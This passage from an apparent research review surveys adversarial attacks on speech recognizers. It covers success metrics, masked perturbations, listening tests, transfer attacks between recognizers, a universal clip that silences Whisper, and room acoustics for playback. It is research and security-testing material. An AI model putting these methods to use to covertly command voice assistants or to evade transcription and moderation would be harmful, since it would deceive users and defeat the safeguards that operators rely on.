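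Some attacks partly succeed, as Olivier and Raj (2022) show in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on seven recognizers, with 100 recordings each. It produced the exact target every time against the five Transformer-based models, 91% of the time against a recurrent CTC model (WER 4.63%), and 66% of the time against a recurrent encoder-decoder model (WER 16.98%). A third of the attacks on the encoder-decoder model failed, which a WER of 17% alone would not reveal. If the targets were all about equally long, the failed attacks on both recurrent models still got roughly half the words right.

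An attack's measured success can depend as much on the stopping rule as on the attack itself. In one test, Schönherr and colleagues ran 1,000 steps at their strictest noise setting, with the same target text for 72 speech recordings, and measured a WER of 129%. In another, they used the same algorithm but checked the transcript every 100 steps, stopped at the first exact match and allowed up to 5,000 steps. They also avoided pairing long targets with short recordings. The attack then failed in at most 9 of 100 cases at each of three noise settings, including the strictest.

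WER also treats all words alike. "Test sentense", a harmless misspelling that Carlini and Wagner used as an example, has a WER of 50%. Changing "lock the front door" to "unlock the front door" reverses the command but has a WER of only 25%. Counting characters instead of words still makes the two errors look about equally serious, since the misspelling changes 1 character in 13 and the reversed command changes 2 in 19. For someone whose calls are being searched for a particular name, only an error in that name matters.

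Abdullah and colleagues suggest recording how much of the audio the attacker has to change (a single speech sound, a word or the whole sentence) and how much of the transcript changes. These measurements distinguish an attack that alters one sound and garbles a sentence from one that alters the whole recording to change one word. They don't show whether the changed words were important.

### Choosing the target text

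Success rates for targeted attacks also depend on which texts the researcher tries to make the system transcribe. Carlini and Wagner chose their target texts at random. Qin and colleagues took 1,000 targets from other recordings in the same collection but matched them to the originals in length, because they thought it unrealistic to turn a ten-word clip into a twenty-word sentence. Olivier and Raj used whichever of three target sentences was closest in length to the original.

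Schönherr and colleagues measured the effect of length by varying the number of phones (individual speech sounds) in the target per second of audio, making 200 adversarial examples for each rate. The WER was lowest at about four phones per second, did not improve much at lower rates, and rose clearly at higher ones. Matching lengths therefore makes an experiment more consistent but leaves out the hard cases.

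Some researchers use a single short command as the target. Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, tried to make DeepSpeech transcribe 100 recordings as "open the door" and succeeded every time. This is a realistic goal for someone attacking a voice assistant. But Lu and colleagues' results with "thank you" and longer phrases suggest that short everyday phrases are easier to force than whole sentences, so this 100% is a weaker result than the 100% Qin and colleagues reached with a thousand different sentences.

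### The signal-to-noise ratio and its variants

The most common measure of the perturbation's size is the signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, in decibels:

$$\text{SNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\lVert x \rVert_2}{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}$$

The norm $\lVert x \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared samples, so the SNR measures the overall strength of the speech $x$ relative to the perturbation δ. A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation relative to the speech.

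| SNR | Strength of perturbation relative to speech | Energy of perturbation relative to speech |
|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 1/10 | 1/100 |
| 30 dB | about 1/32 | 1/1,000 |
| 40 dB | 1/100 | 1/10,000 |

Olivier and Raj treat 20 decibels as roughly the level at which noise does not disturb comprehension, and 30 to 40 decibels as roughly imperceptible. They stress that both marks are approximate. (Their printed formula puts the 20 inside the logarithm, which would give 2.3 instead of 20 for a perturbation one tenth as strong as the speech. The limit they actually set on δ matches the standard formula.)

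The SNR is a single figure for the whole recording, so loud passages dominate it. The segmental SNR instead divides the recording into $K$ short segments, computes the SNR of each in decibels and takes the average:

$$\text{SNR}_{\text{seg}} = \frac{10}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log_{10} \frac{\sum_{t \in k} x_t^2}{\sum_{t \in k} \delta_t^2}$$

As the formula shows, a smaller value of this measure means a larger perturbation. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Deep Neural Network-Based Voice Processing Systems* (Chen, Li and Huang, 2021) recommends the measure but mistakenly says that a smaller value means a smaller perturbation.

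The decibel figures that Carlini and Wagner report compare peaks instead:

$$\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) = 20 \log_{10} \max_i |\delta_i| - 20 \log_{10} \max_i |x_i|$$

On the peak measure, a quieter perturbation has a more negative value. The magnitude of that value can differ widely from the SNR, so their average of −31 decibels does not imply an SNR of 31. Suppose the first half of a recording is speech with an amplitude of 1, the second half is a pause with background noise at 0.01, and the perturbation has an amplitude of 0.01 throughout. The SNR is 37 decibels. The segmental SNR, with each half as one segment, is the average of 40 and 0, or 20 decibels. The peak measure is −40 decibels. Only the segmental SNR reflects that the perturbation is as strong as the background noise in the pause, where a listener would be most likely to hear it.

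The measures can also disagree in the other direction. A one-sample click as strong as the speech has an SNR of about 49 decibels in a five-second recording, which easily counts as "imperceptible" by the rule of thumb. On the peak measure it scores 0, meaning that its peak is as high as the speech's.

When experiments use different recordings and different measures of distortion, it can be impossible to tell whether their results conflict. Olivier and Raj tried the Kenansville attack, which removes the weakest frequencies from a recording. They found that it hardly affected their recognizers at signal-to-noise ratios above 20 decibels, and that people could easily hear the change at lower ratios. They could not say whether this contradicted the original results, because the earlier experiments differed from theirs in both respects.

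### Hiding a perturbation under the speech

A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called frequency masking. A weaker form of masking occurs just before and after a loud sound. MP3 compression uses masking to discard parts of a recording that people would not hear, and an attacker can use it to decide where to put a perturbation.

To do this, Qin and colleagues first work out what the original recording can hide:

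1. They cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, or 0.128 seconds, and compute the strength of each frequency.
2. They find the maskers, which are peaks in the spectrum that are loud enough to hear on their own and are the strongest in their neighbourhood.
3. They estimate how far each masker raises the hearing threshold at nearby frequencies and combine the results with the threshold in silence. This gives a masking threshold $\theta_x(k)$ for every frequency $k$ in the window.

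The attack then adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\ell_\theta(x,\delta) = \frac{1}{\lfloor N/2 \rfloor + 1} \sum_{k=0}^{\lfloor N/2 \rfloor} \max\{\bar{p}_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\, 0\}$$

$N$ is the window length and $\bar{p}_\delta(k)$ is the strength of the perturbation at frequency $k$, in decibels. If the threshold at some frequency is 50 decibels, a perturbation of 45 decibels adds no penalty and one of 56 adds a penalty of 6. The attacker can therefore use a lot of energy as long as the speech masks it.

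Minimizing this penalty from the start didn't work well, because it is hard to push a large perturbation under the threshold and fool the recognizer at the same time. Qin and colleagues therefore begin with an ordinary attack that keeps the peak of the perturbation small. They then remove the limit on the peak and add the penalty with a low weight, which they raise when the attack is succeeding and lower when it fails. All 1,000 of their adversarial examples produced the exact target sentence.

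A year earlier, Schönherr and colleagues had pursued the same goal with a different method. They used the hearing thresholds from MP3 compression to scale the gradient, so that each step changes the sound most where the perturbation is furthest below its limit and not at all where it has reached the limit. A parameter λ sets how many decibels above the hearing threshold the limit lies.

The restriction made the attack much harder. Without it, the WER against the target was 1.43% after 500 steps. With λ at 20 decibels, the WER rose to 64.29%, while φ, a measure of how far the perturbation exceeds the hearing threshold on average, fell from 11.62 to 7.04 decibels. Using forced alignment to choose when in the recording each target sound should occur lowered the WER to 36.43% and φ to 5.49 decibels. In a separate comparison, doubling the steps to 1,000 also lowered the WER but, for speech, usually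 made the noise more audible.

Masking also explains an apparent disagreement about music. Carlini and Wagner needed a louder perturbation to hide a phrase in classical music than in speech, whereas Schönherr and colleagues found music much easier to use and recommend it to attackers. The two teams attacked different recognizers, but both results could hold even for the same one, because music can mask more noise than speech can. A perturbation in music can therefore be stronger and still be harder to hear.

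### When the measures disagree

Szurley and Kolter show that the SNR can be a misleading measure of audibility. They compared an ordinary attack on DeepSpeech with one that also penalized audible frequencies, and scored the results with PESQ, which predicts how people would rate the quality of a phone call, up to a maximum of 4.5. The penalty lowered the SNR from 27.9 to 24.1 decibels, which suggests a more audible perturbation, yet the PESQ score improved from 3.3 to 4.0. They argue that the penalty concentrates the noise at frequencies that the speech covers, where more of it can go unnoticed. When they weighted the penalty more heavily, the PESQ score came close to the maximum before the attack began to fail.

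They present PESQ as a way to replace listening tests. Abdullah and colleagues object that such programs were built to detect telephone-line faults, such as lost packets and jitter, and that attackers add quite different sounds. So although the masked perturbation was probably the less audible one, a high PESQ score doesn't show that nobody would hear it.

Listener ratings confirm that two sounds with equal energy can differ in audibility. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025), 20 people rated speech with adversarial perturbations and the same speech with white noise of equal energy added. They preferred the adversarial versions, especially at higher noise levels.

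A perturbation can leave speech easy to understand and still be noticeable. *TransferBreaker* (2026), which describes an attack on recent recognizers, reports computed scores for about four hours of Polish speech. Every example had an SNR of 27 decibels. The speech scored 0.97 out of 1 on STOI, which predicts whether people can understand the words, but only 3.0 on PESQ, which predicts how good the speech sounds. The PESQ score was lower mainly because of a steady hiss in the pauses between words, which may be faintly audible.

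### What listeners hear

Listening tests measure audibility directly, but the result depends on what listeners are asked. Schönherr and colleagues first tested whether people could still understand the speech. They asked 22 listeners to transcribe 21 clips each, over headphones in a soundproofed chamber. The listeners' WER was 12.59% for the original recordings and 12.61% for the adversarial ones. None of them made out the hidden text or recognized the perturbation as speech when they heard it alone.

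A second test measured sound quality. Thirty listeners compared several versions of nine clips with the original and rated each version from 0 to 100. The versions included the original itself and, as a low-quality reference, an adversarial example made without hearing thresholds. The researchers excluded three listeners who could not reliably tell these two apart from the rest. The others almost always rated the original close to 100. They usually rated the masked adversarial examples lower, though clearly above the low-quality reference. The masked examples often scored about as well as the original for only one clip, of birdsong. So the perturbation did not affect how well people understood the words, but most people could hear it when they had the original to compare.

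The ratings are another reason to distrust the SNR. By that measure, the examples made with λ at 20 decibels were quieter than those made with λ at 0, but listeners slightly preferred those at 0, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Qin and colleagues asked three questions about the same kind of audio. They recruited 80 people online, gave each person 20 tasks for one of the questions, and let them replay the clips. They removed three people who failed checks with obvious answers.

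| Question | Unaltered recordings | Masked attack | Carlini-Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this clip contain any background noise? (share answering yes) | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Which of two clips sounds more natural? (share choosing the original over the attack) | 50% expected by chance | 66% | 82% |
| Are these two clips identical? (share answering yes) | 85%, when they were | 76% | 24% |

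The masked attack is close to imperceptible when judged by the first question, since the gap between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. On the second question, people could often pick out the original when they heard both versions. Qin and colleagues consider the first question the most realistic because the victim of an attack normally has no clean copy to compare. That is a good argument for a voice assistant in someone's home, but it would be weaker for a well-known song or a widely shared speech, where a suspicious listener could find the original.

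Listeners can also judge the same recording differently depending on what else is in the test. In a second study, Qin and colleagues used much noisier examples, designed to survive playback in a room. Listeners reported noise in 6% of their answers about unaltered recordings, compared with 19% in the first study. The researchers think that hearing obviously noisy clips made the clean ones easier to recognize.

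More recent studies have not settled on one design:

- *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) concerns attacks on noise-removal software. Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers with high-quality equipment took an ABX test, in which the listener hears clips A and B and then has to say which of them matches a third clip, X. On average they did not do significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing, but they varied a great deal, and a less conservative statistical test might have found a difference.
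- *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) describes a method for protecting speech from automatic transcription. Online participants rated the sound quality of 25 clips, five unaltered and five from each of four attacks. The new method beat its three rivals by between 1.35 and 1.75 points, a large margin, though five clips per attack is a narrow basis for it.
- *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) deals with attacks on the software that turns speech into units a language model can process. Twenty volunteers rated noise, wording and the speaker's voice separately. This seems useful, because one attack in the comparison scored 3.32 for preserving the words but only 1.66 for preserving the voice.
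- *GhostWord* (2026) tests the trigger for a backdoor, a weakness that an attacker plants during training. Twenty listeners heard 50 clips each and tried to identify the altered word from three candidates, or answered "None". They were right 42.4% of the time. The paper treats this as only modestly better than chance, but guessing would give 33% at most, so over 1,000 answers the listeners were probably hearing something.

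These studies use few listeners, and a result that isn't statistically significant does not prove that the sounds are indistinguishable. Even when 15 or 20 people score near chance on average, a few of them may reliably hear the perturbation, which matters if an attack has to go unnoticed in a crowded room.

### Why no single number predicts audibility

Abdullah and colleagues point out that listening studies rarely account for age, first language, hearing range, audio equipment or background noise, all of which affect what people hear and understand. The studies above differ in most of these respects. Schönherr and colleagues' transcribers were all non-native English speakers and worked in near-ideal silence. Qin and colleagues did not record their participants' ages and had to rely on the participants' own headphones. A perturbation that passes one of these tests could therefore fail the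 other.

Masking models have a related weakness in that they assume a standard playback level. Whether a faint sound is audible depends on how loudly someone plays the recording, which a digital file doesn't specify. Szurley and Kolter acknowledge that the assumed level is only an approximation. A perturbation too faint to hear at that level may become audible when someone turns the volume up. The models' hearing thresholds also come from experiments with average listeners, and some people hear better than average.

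Image research has a similar problem. Qin and colleagues call the usual measures of pixel change "highly-limited" and urge researchers to look for measures closer to human judgement. Speech researchers are better off in one respect, because audio engineers had already built detailed models of human hearing to compress audio, and an attacker can optimize against these models directly.

Crude measures of perturbation size do less harm with images than with speech. Some image perturbations are too small to change the stored 8-bit brightness values, so a person would almost certainly not notice them. The Carlini-Wagner attack on speech keeps the perturbation small by a similar standard, but people still heard noise in two thirds of the clips. Image researchers also mostly agree on which limits to use. For speech, one paper may report a peak of −31 decibels, another an SNR of 27, another a PESQ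 score of 4.0 and another that 23% of listeners heard noise. These figures can't be converted into one another without the audio.

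## Moving an attack from one recognizer to another

Most commercial recognizers are closed. Image researchers attack closed systems through a substitute model, and a security tester without access to the parameters can do the same. The attacker trains the substitute on the closed system's answers to queries, uses white-box access to the substitute to build adversarial examples, and submits them to the closed system. The method depends on transfer, meaning that examples built on one model also fool another, which image researchers have observed even between very different classifiers. Abdullah and colleagues mention one hypothesis for why transfer happens: every model gets a large region of possible inputs wrong, and the regions of two models overlap a good deal.

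When Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech in 2018, they left open whether audio adversarial examples transfer between models, as image examples do. The first large experiment suggested that audio examples almost never transfer.

### The 2020 experiment

Abdullah and colleagues set up their test to favour the attacker. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on LibriSpeech, a widely used collection of audiobook recordings. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the random choices made in training. The team then ran the Carlini-Wagner attack for 1,000 steps on 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly, targeting eleven phrases such as "open the door" and "transfer money to my account". They kept both the quiet adversarial examples and louder ones that the attacked copy mistranscribed with high confidence, because confident errors transfer better between image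 models.

None of the 17,243 examples produced its target on another copy. The target didn't even appear among the other copies' ten most likely transcripts. The team then trained nine more copies with the seed held constant as well, and again nothing transferred. PGD, with a looser limit on the perturbation and only high-confidence examples, also failed every time. (The table for PGD gives a total of 239,968 examples, though its rows add up to 304,261.)

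Abdullah and colleagues say attacks failed to transfer between same-seed copies because of the graphics cards used in training. The cards don't always do calculations in the same order, so small rounding differences build up and identical training runs end with different parameters. This explains why the copies differed, but not why the differences were enough to stop an attack. Image researchers train on the same hardware, and their adversarial examples still transfer. After the PGD runs, the team wrote that the cause must be some inherent property of speech recognizers, which they did not identify.

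They did find one case where transfer works. Instead of a malicious phrase, they targeted a text that the recognizer already ranked second or third, such as "Mary belittled a lamb" for "Mary had a little lamb". With the second-ranked text, 6.5% of the quiet examples and 40% of the loud ones transferred, compared with 3% and 31% for the third-ranked text. Some of these successes may have little to do with the attack, because any loud noise could cause a mistake that a recognizer was already close to making.

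Other researchers got similar results but disagreed about the reason. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* reports limited transfer between DeepSpeech and a Transformer encoder-decoder. Chen and colleagues suspected that the 2020 perturbations had overfitted to the copy they were made on. They pointed to CommanderSong, an attack that hides commands in songs. It added random noise during optimization, and its examples transferred from Kaldi to an iFlytek recognizer. This is evidence of targeted transfer, but a song can hide a much stronger perturbation than clean speech can.

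### Why whole sentences transfer badly

Two years later, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues looked for the cause by changing one part of the recognizer at a time (*Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*). With DeepSpeech, transfer stayed at 0% whatever they changed, so they built a toy recognizer with about 250,000 parameters that transcribes one-second clips of the spoken numbers one to nine. It kept the usual MFCCs, recurrent network and output for each frame. They trained five copies with identical settings, designed attacks to make each copy output each wrong number, and counted how often the other four gave the same wrong answer.

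| Change to the toy recognizer | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Trainable layers instead of MFCCs | 60% |
| Convolutional layer instead of the recurrent one | 88% |
| One label per clip instead of a character per frame | 99% |
| 30 possible words instead of 9 | 19% |
| Four spoken numbers per recording instead of one | 4% |
| Pictures of handwritten digits instead of audio | 19% |

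The last row shows that audio itself doesn't prevent attacks from transferring. When the team fed images through the speech pipeline, attacks transferred less well than they did with audio. The team thinks this is because flattening each image into one long row separates neighbouring pixels. When they kept the audio but asked for a single label, as an image classifier does, almost every example transferred.

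Longer sequences transfer less often, by about as much as multiplication predicts. If each number transferred independently 42% of the time, four in a row would transfer 0.42⁴, or 3%, of the time, and the measured rate was 4%. By the same reasoning, a fifteen-word sentence would transfer half the time only if each word transferred more than 95% of the time. Real words aren't independent, so this is a rough guide, but it shows how a moderate difference between two recognizers can reduce the success rate for whole sentences to nearly zero.

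Olivier and colleagues tested the same idea by making the image task harder and the speech task easier. On a CIFAR-10 image classifier, the attack had to produce several wrong labels in a set order. For a picture of an airplane, it might have to make "car" the most likely label, "bird" the second and "frog" the third. The white-box attack still succeeded more than 95% of the time, but transfer fell from above 30% for a single label to nearly 10% as they fixed more of the ranking. For speech, they trained five small Conformers and tried only to add the word "But" to the start of the correct transcript. On average, 18% of these examples transferred, compared with none of the full phrases in 2020.

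A good part of the gap between images and speech comes from how much of the output the attacker is trying to control. An attack on an image classifier usually has to change one label, while there are about 10²⁶ possible combinations of five English words.

Abdullah and colleagues expected real recognizers to stay safe from transferred attacks, because the features that block transfer also make recognizers accurate. That is true of long outputs and large vocabularies, which every general recognizer needs. The argument was weaker for MFCCs and recurrent networks, because wav2vec 2.0 already used neither.

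### Recognizers with similar pretraining

The first stage of wav2vec 2.0's training, called self-supervised pretraining, uses speech without transcripts. In 2022, Olivier and Raj moved attacks between several pairs of recognizers and noticed that this stage matters a great deal for transfer. In the table below, an attack transferred if the word error rate (WER) is high in the third column or low in the fourth.

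| Built on | Tried on | Untargeted PGD: WER against correct text | Targeted Carlini-Wagner: WER against target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent CTC | Recurrent encoder-decoder with the same encoder | 121% | 86% |
| Transformer CTC | Recurrent encoder-decoder | 14% | 96% |
| Recurrent CTC | Transformer encoder-decoder | 34% | 108% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | 80% | 48% |
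| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 84% | 61% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 large | 46% | 91% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 37% | 63% |

(The hours refer to the transcribed speech used for fine-tuning.)

The models in the top three rows learned only from transcribed speech, and targeted attacks hardly transferred between them, even between two with the same encoder. Attacks transferred between the two wav2vec 2.0 base models produced about half of the target text. These two models start from the same pretrained encoder, but that doesn't fully explain the transfer. Attacks built on the large model also partly worked on the base model, although the large model has a different architecture and its own starting weights. Attacks in the opposite direction mostly failed.

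Untargeted PGD attacks transferred almost perfectly between the two recurrent models that share an encoder, and partly from the recurrent CTC model to the Transformer. The claim that speech attacks don't transfer has always been mainly about targeted attacks.

Olivier and Raj also attacked the wav2vec 2.0 base encoder before any fine-tuning. The attack needs no transcript. It chooses a small perturbation $\delta$ to maximize $\lVert c(x+\delta) - c(x)\rVert_2^2$, where $c(x)$ is the encoder's representation of the recording $x$. At an SNR of 20 decibels, the WER of the two recognizers fine-tuned from that encoder rose to 82% and 96%. The large wav2vec 2.0 model stayed at 10%, and the supervised recognizers at 8% to 23%. An attacker who knows which public encoder a company started from can therefore severely degrade its recognizer without knowing anything about the fine-tuning.

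Later that year, Olivier and colleagues designed an attack to transfer between recognizers. They gave each of 85 LibriSpeech recordings a target transcript of similar length and optimized each perturbation against two substitutes at once, wav2vec 2.0 large and HuBERT large, a similar model pretrained on a different task. They ran the attack for 10,000 steps and kept the version that worked best on a third model. Dropout stayed on throughout, disabling a random part of the network at each step so that the perturbation couldn't depend on any one detail of a substitute.

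They then tried the examples, which had an average SNR of 30 decibels, on twelve other recognizers:

| Self-supervised pretraining of the attacked recognizer | Number of recognizers | Target words reproduced | Word errors against correct text |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the same collections as the substitutes | 6 | 50–81% | 100% |
| Wholly or partly on other collections | 2 | 20–22% | 100% |
| None | 4 | 6–8% | 63–91% |

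The third column gives one minus the WER, not the share of perfect transcripts. A score of 81% means roughly four in five words were right. That would often be enough to recognize a command, but the exact-match rule of 2020 would have counted it as a failure. In the last column, the four recognizers without self-supervised pretraining still got most words wrong, although one of them made errors in 22% of words even on unaltered speech.

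To check that pretraining was the cause, the team compared wav2vec 2.0 models with 60,000 hours of pretraining, 960 hours or none, all fine-tuned on the same 960 hours of transcribed speech. They used a simpler attack and scored characters instead of words. When they moved an attack between pretrained models with different starting weights, the second model output 25% to 47% of the target characters. This fell to 2% to 11% when only one of the two models had pretraining. The two models without pretraining scored 19% and 23% on each other's attacks, which is about the share of characters that two unrelated English sentences have in common.

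The models without pretraining were also less accurate, which could have distorted the comparison. Olivier and colleagues therefore added a pretrained model fine-tuned on only ten hours of speech. Its WER was 11.1%, close to the 9.1% and 11.3% of the models without pretraining. Attacks from the two large pretrained models still got about 43% of characters right on this model, so accuracy is unlikely to explain the difference.

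Without dropout, the attack also succeeded faster on the substitute but hardly transferred. This partly supports Chen and colleagues' suspicion that earlier perturbations had overfitted. But overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because adding dropout didn't make attacks transfer between recognizers without self-supervised pretraining.

Olivier and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have more learned features in common than models trained only to transcribe. A model trained only to transcribe can rely on any of several redundant cues in the sound, so two such models may use different ones. Self-supervised pretraining hides parts of the audio and trains the network to predict them from the rest, which encourages it to learn as much about the sound as possible. This would explain why attacks transfer less well between models pretrained on different data. The team considered the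 overlap in features too difficult to measure directly, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

### Fine-tuned copies of public models

Many organizations now fine-tune a public model such as Whisper on their own recordings and keep the result private. *TransferBreaker*, an October 2026 paper, measures how well this secrecy protects against attacks. The attacker has the public model but knows nothing else about the private one and never queries it. Nafez, Mousavi and colleagues fine-tuned four models (two versions of Whisper, a large wav2vec 2.0 and Meta's MMS-1B) on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. They then used the public versions to build untargeted PGD examples with an SNR of at least 27 decibels.

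Keeping the models private gave very little protection. The attack raised their average word error rate (WER) from 16.4% to 92.6%, and the WER was at least 68.4% in all twelve combinations. Even fine-tuning on 1,000 hours of speech did not remove the vulnerability.

OpenAI trained Whisper on audio with transcripts, so the self-supervised pretraining in Olivier and colleagues' account can't explain why attacks carry over to Whisper's fine-tuned versions. The most likely reason is that fine-tuning changes the original parameters too little to stop them. This makes a private fine-tuned model easy to attack using the public model it came from, but it is little evidence that attacks transfer between unrelated recognizers. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, for example, noise built for wav2vec 2.0 had almost no effect on a small Whisper model.

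The same paper proposes a defence, a form of adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples. For a recording $x$ with transcript $y$, it minimizes

$$\ell(f(x),\, y) + c_1\,\ell(f(x+\delta),\, y) + \frac{c_2}{d}\,\lVert h(x+\delta) - h_0(x)\rVert_2^2 .$$

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning of the private model $f$, and the second trains it to produce the correct transcript under attack. The third keeps the private model's internal representation of the attacked audio, $h$, close to the public model's representation of the clean audio, $h_0$, where $d$ is the size of these representations. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ weight the added terms.

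This method differs from standard adversarial training in how it chooses δ. Standard adversarial training computes each perturbation on the model being trained, which, for small perturbations, amounts to reducing the model's sensitivity in every direction at once. Nafez and colleagues argue that this is too hard to achieve for a recognizer with long outputs. They compute half of their perturbations on the frozen public model, so training concentrates on the directions that an attacker with that model would use. The other half come from a mixture of both models' gradients, weighted mostly towards the public model at first and then shifting towards the private one.

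| Fine-tuning method | WER on unaltered speech | WER under attacks built on the public model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Standard adversarial | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% |

An attacker who knows about the defence can cause more errors. Nafez and colleagues tested this by applying the same training procedure to the public model with other data, then crafting attacks on the resulting model without querying the defended one. In the six combinations of model and language that they tested this way, the defended models' WER was between 37% and 49%, compared with 17% to 33% under attacks crafted on the public model. The defended models also make more errors on ordinary speech than the undefended ones.

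The experiment doesn't cover targeted attacks. Ruining a transcript is much easier than choosing its words, so the 92.6% is not evidence that an attacker could make these private recognizers write a chosen command.

If a shared encoder spreads a weakness to everything built on it, a more robust encoder might spread protection in the same way. Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, tested this, also in October 2026. They use "transferable" in a different sense, for robustness that carries over to new tasks. Their systems leave the pretrained encoder unchanged, mix the outputs of its layers with learned weights, and put a small linear classifier on top. Such a classifier keeps its answer if

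$$\lVert r(x,\delta)\rVert_2 < m(x),$$

where $r$ is how far the perturbation moves the mixed representation and $m$ is the distance to the nearest point at which the answer would change.

They work on the two sides separately. Before anyone has chosen a task, they train the encoder on unlabelled speech so that perturbations change its representations less. They do this for every layer because a later task could use any of them. Once the task is known, they adjust only the classifier to increase $m$, without using more adversarial examples.

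The team tested wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM on recognizing keywords, intentions, speakers and emotions. An answer counted as robust only if it stayed correct under four white-box attacks at 30 decibels. Training the encoder raised the share of robust answers by 46.4 percentage points on average, and adjusting the classifier added another 4 points. With wav2vec 2.0, robust keyword recognition rose from 5.5% to 67.4%, while accuracy on unaltered clips fell from 95.2% to 92.3%. Training only the last layer gave about half the benefit of training all the layers.

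All four tasks have a fixed list of answers, so they are closer to image classification than to transcription. As in the calculation for long sequences, a small chance of error in each word adds up over a sentence. The encoder method looks promising, but there is no evidence yet that it protects a transcript.

### One sound for many recordings

Carlini and Wagner also asked about universal perturbations, single sounds that work on many recordings. These may work on only one recognizer, so universality is different from transferability, which a perturbation can have even if it works on only one recording. Lu and colleagues provided one answer with four-second clips that made an encoder-decoder model write "thank you" before almost any sentence.

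Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, found a much shorter sound that makes Whisper write nothing at all. Whisper stops transcribing when its decoder outputs a special marker for the end of the text. The attack looks for a clip $a$ that, placed in front of any recording, makes this marker the first thing Whisper writes. Over $J$ training recordings it solves

$$\max_{a} \prod_{j=1}^{J} P\big(y_1 = \text{end} \mid a \oplus x^{(j)}\big) \quad \text{such that} \quad \lVert a\rVert_\infty \le 0.02,$$

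where ⊕ means playing one sound after the other. The clip lasts 0.64 seconds, and the limit keeps it quieter than typical speech. Judging by its spectrum, Raina and colleagues expect it to sound like static.

Adversarial audio clips, each trained for one of eight Whisper models, made that model return empty transcripts for between 97.8% and 99.7% of new LibriSpeech recordings. A random clip of the same length had no effect. The recordings the attack failed on were mostly long. For the medium model, they averaged 43 words, compared with 17 for the rest, and even their transcripts shrank to an average of 25 words. The clips often worked on other collections of speech too, and when Whisper was translating instead of transcribing.

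These results cover new recordings and new tasks, but they don't show that a clip made for one Whisper model silences another, because each model had its own clip. Making a clip requires white-box access, which anyone has for Whisper. Once the clip is made, the attack requires no further computation and no knowledge of what the speaker will say, so someone could use it on live speech to avoid automatic moderation or keep a conversation out of a transcript.

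The target, a single symbol at the first step, is also about as simple as possible. Making a recognizer output a whole chosen sentence is harder, even with a perturbation made for one recording. In *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022), Olivier and Raj ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on Whisper, and it produced the exact target for 50% to 90% of sentences.

### What this means for black-box testing

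Shared pretraining has only partly solved the problem of transferring attacks between recognizers. Untargeted attacks now transfer easily from a public model to its fine-tuned copies. A targeted attack can make a second recognizer output half or more of the attacker's chosen words if both recognizers were pretrained on similar speech without transcripts. Targeted attacks on recognizers without such pretraining still transfer about as poorly as they did in 2020. Olivier and colleagues tested only public models, so we can't infer from their results how often a targeted attack would work on a commercial service whose training is secret.

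Success therefore depends heavily on the choice of substitute. The same 85 examples that reproduced 81% of the target words on the largest HuBERT model reproduced 6% on a supervised Transformer from the toolkit SpeechBrain. That Transformer could still be vulnerable, because Olivier and Raj reached the exact target every time when they attacked similar SpeechBrain Transformers with white-box access. So although a successful transfer attack reveals a weakness, a failed one may only mean that the tester picked the wrong substitute.

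A tester who doesn't know where a closed recognizer came from should therefore try substitute models from several families, with dropout on, and report which ones they used. If the developer names the public model behind the product, the tester can start from that model and get much closer to a white-box result. Naming it adds little risk, since an attacker could try the few most popular public models anyway.

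## Attacks played through the air, and the lack of a standard test

Voice assistants receive sound through a microphone, so an attacker usually has to play an adversarial example aloud. Carlini and Wagner's examples failed when played aloud, but several later attacks have worked at least some of the time. It is hard to say how often these attacks succeed in general, because nearly every team has used its own room, equipment and definition of success.

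### From the loudspeaker to the transcript

A loudspeaker reproduces some frequencies more strongly than others. The direct sound reaches the microphone first, followed by reverberation, the weaker copies that have bounced off the walls, floor and furniture. The microphone also picks up background noise and is more sensitive to some frequencies than others. A phone or smart speaker may then adjust the volume, suppress noise and compress the audio before passing it to the recognizer.

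One equation covers most of this. If $x$ is the original recording and δ the perturbation, the microphone records approximately

$$r = h * (x + \delta) + n.$$

Here $n$ is the background noise and $h$ is the room impulse response, the recording that the microphone would make of a single click. The star stands for convolution, which adds up delayed and weakened copies of a signal $s$:

$$(h * s)(k) = \sum_{m=0}^{M-1} h(m)\, s(k-m)$$

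Suppose a room has only one reflection, which arrives three samples after the direct sound at half its strength. Each recorded sample is then the current played sample plus half of the one played three samples earlier. A perturbation with the values 4, −2 and 1, followed by silence, becomes 4, −2, 1, 2, −1 and 0.5. In a real room, $h$ has thousands of nonzero values instead of two.

An echo lasting 0.3 seconds spreads each instant of sound over 4,800 samples at 16,000 samples per second, or 15 frames of 20 milliseconds. If an attacker shapes the perturbation so that one frame resembles an "o" and the next a "p", then after playback each frame will also contain the remains of the 14 before it.

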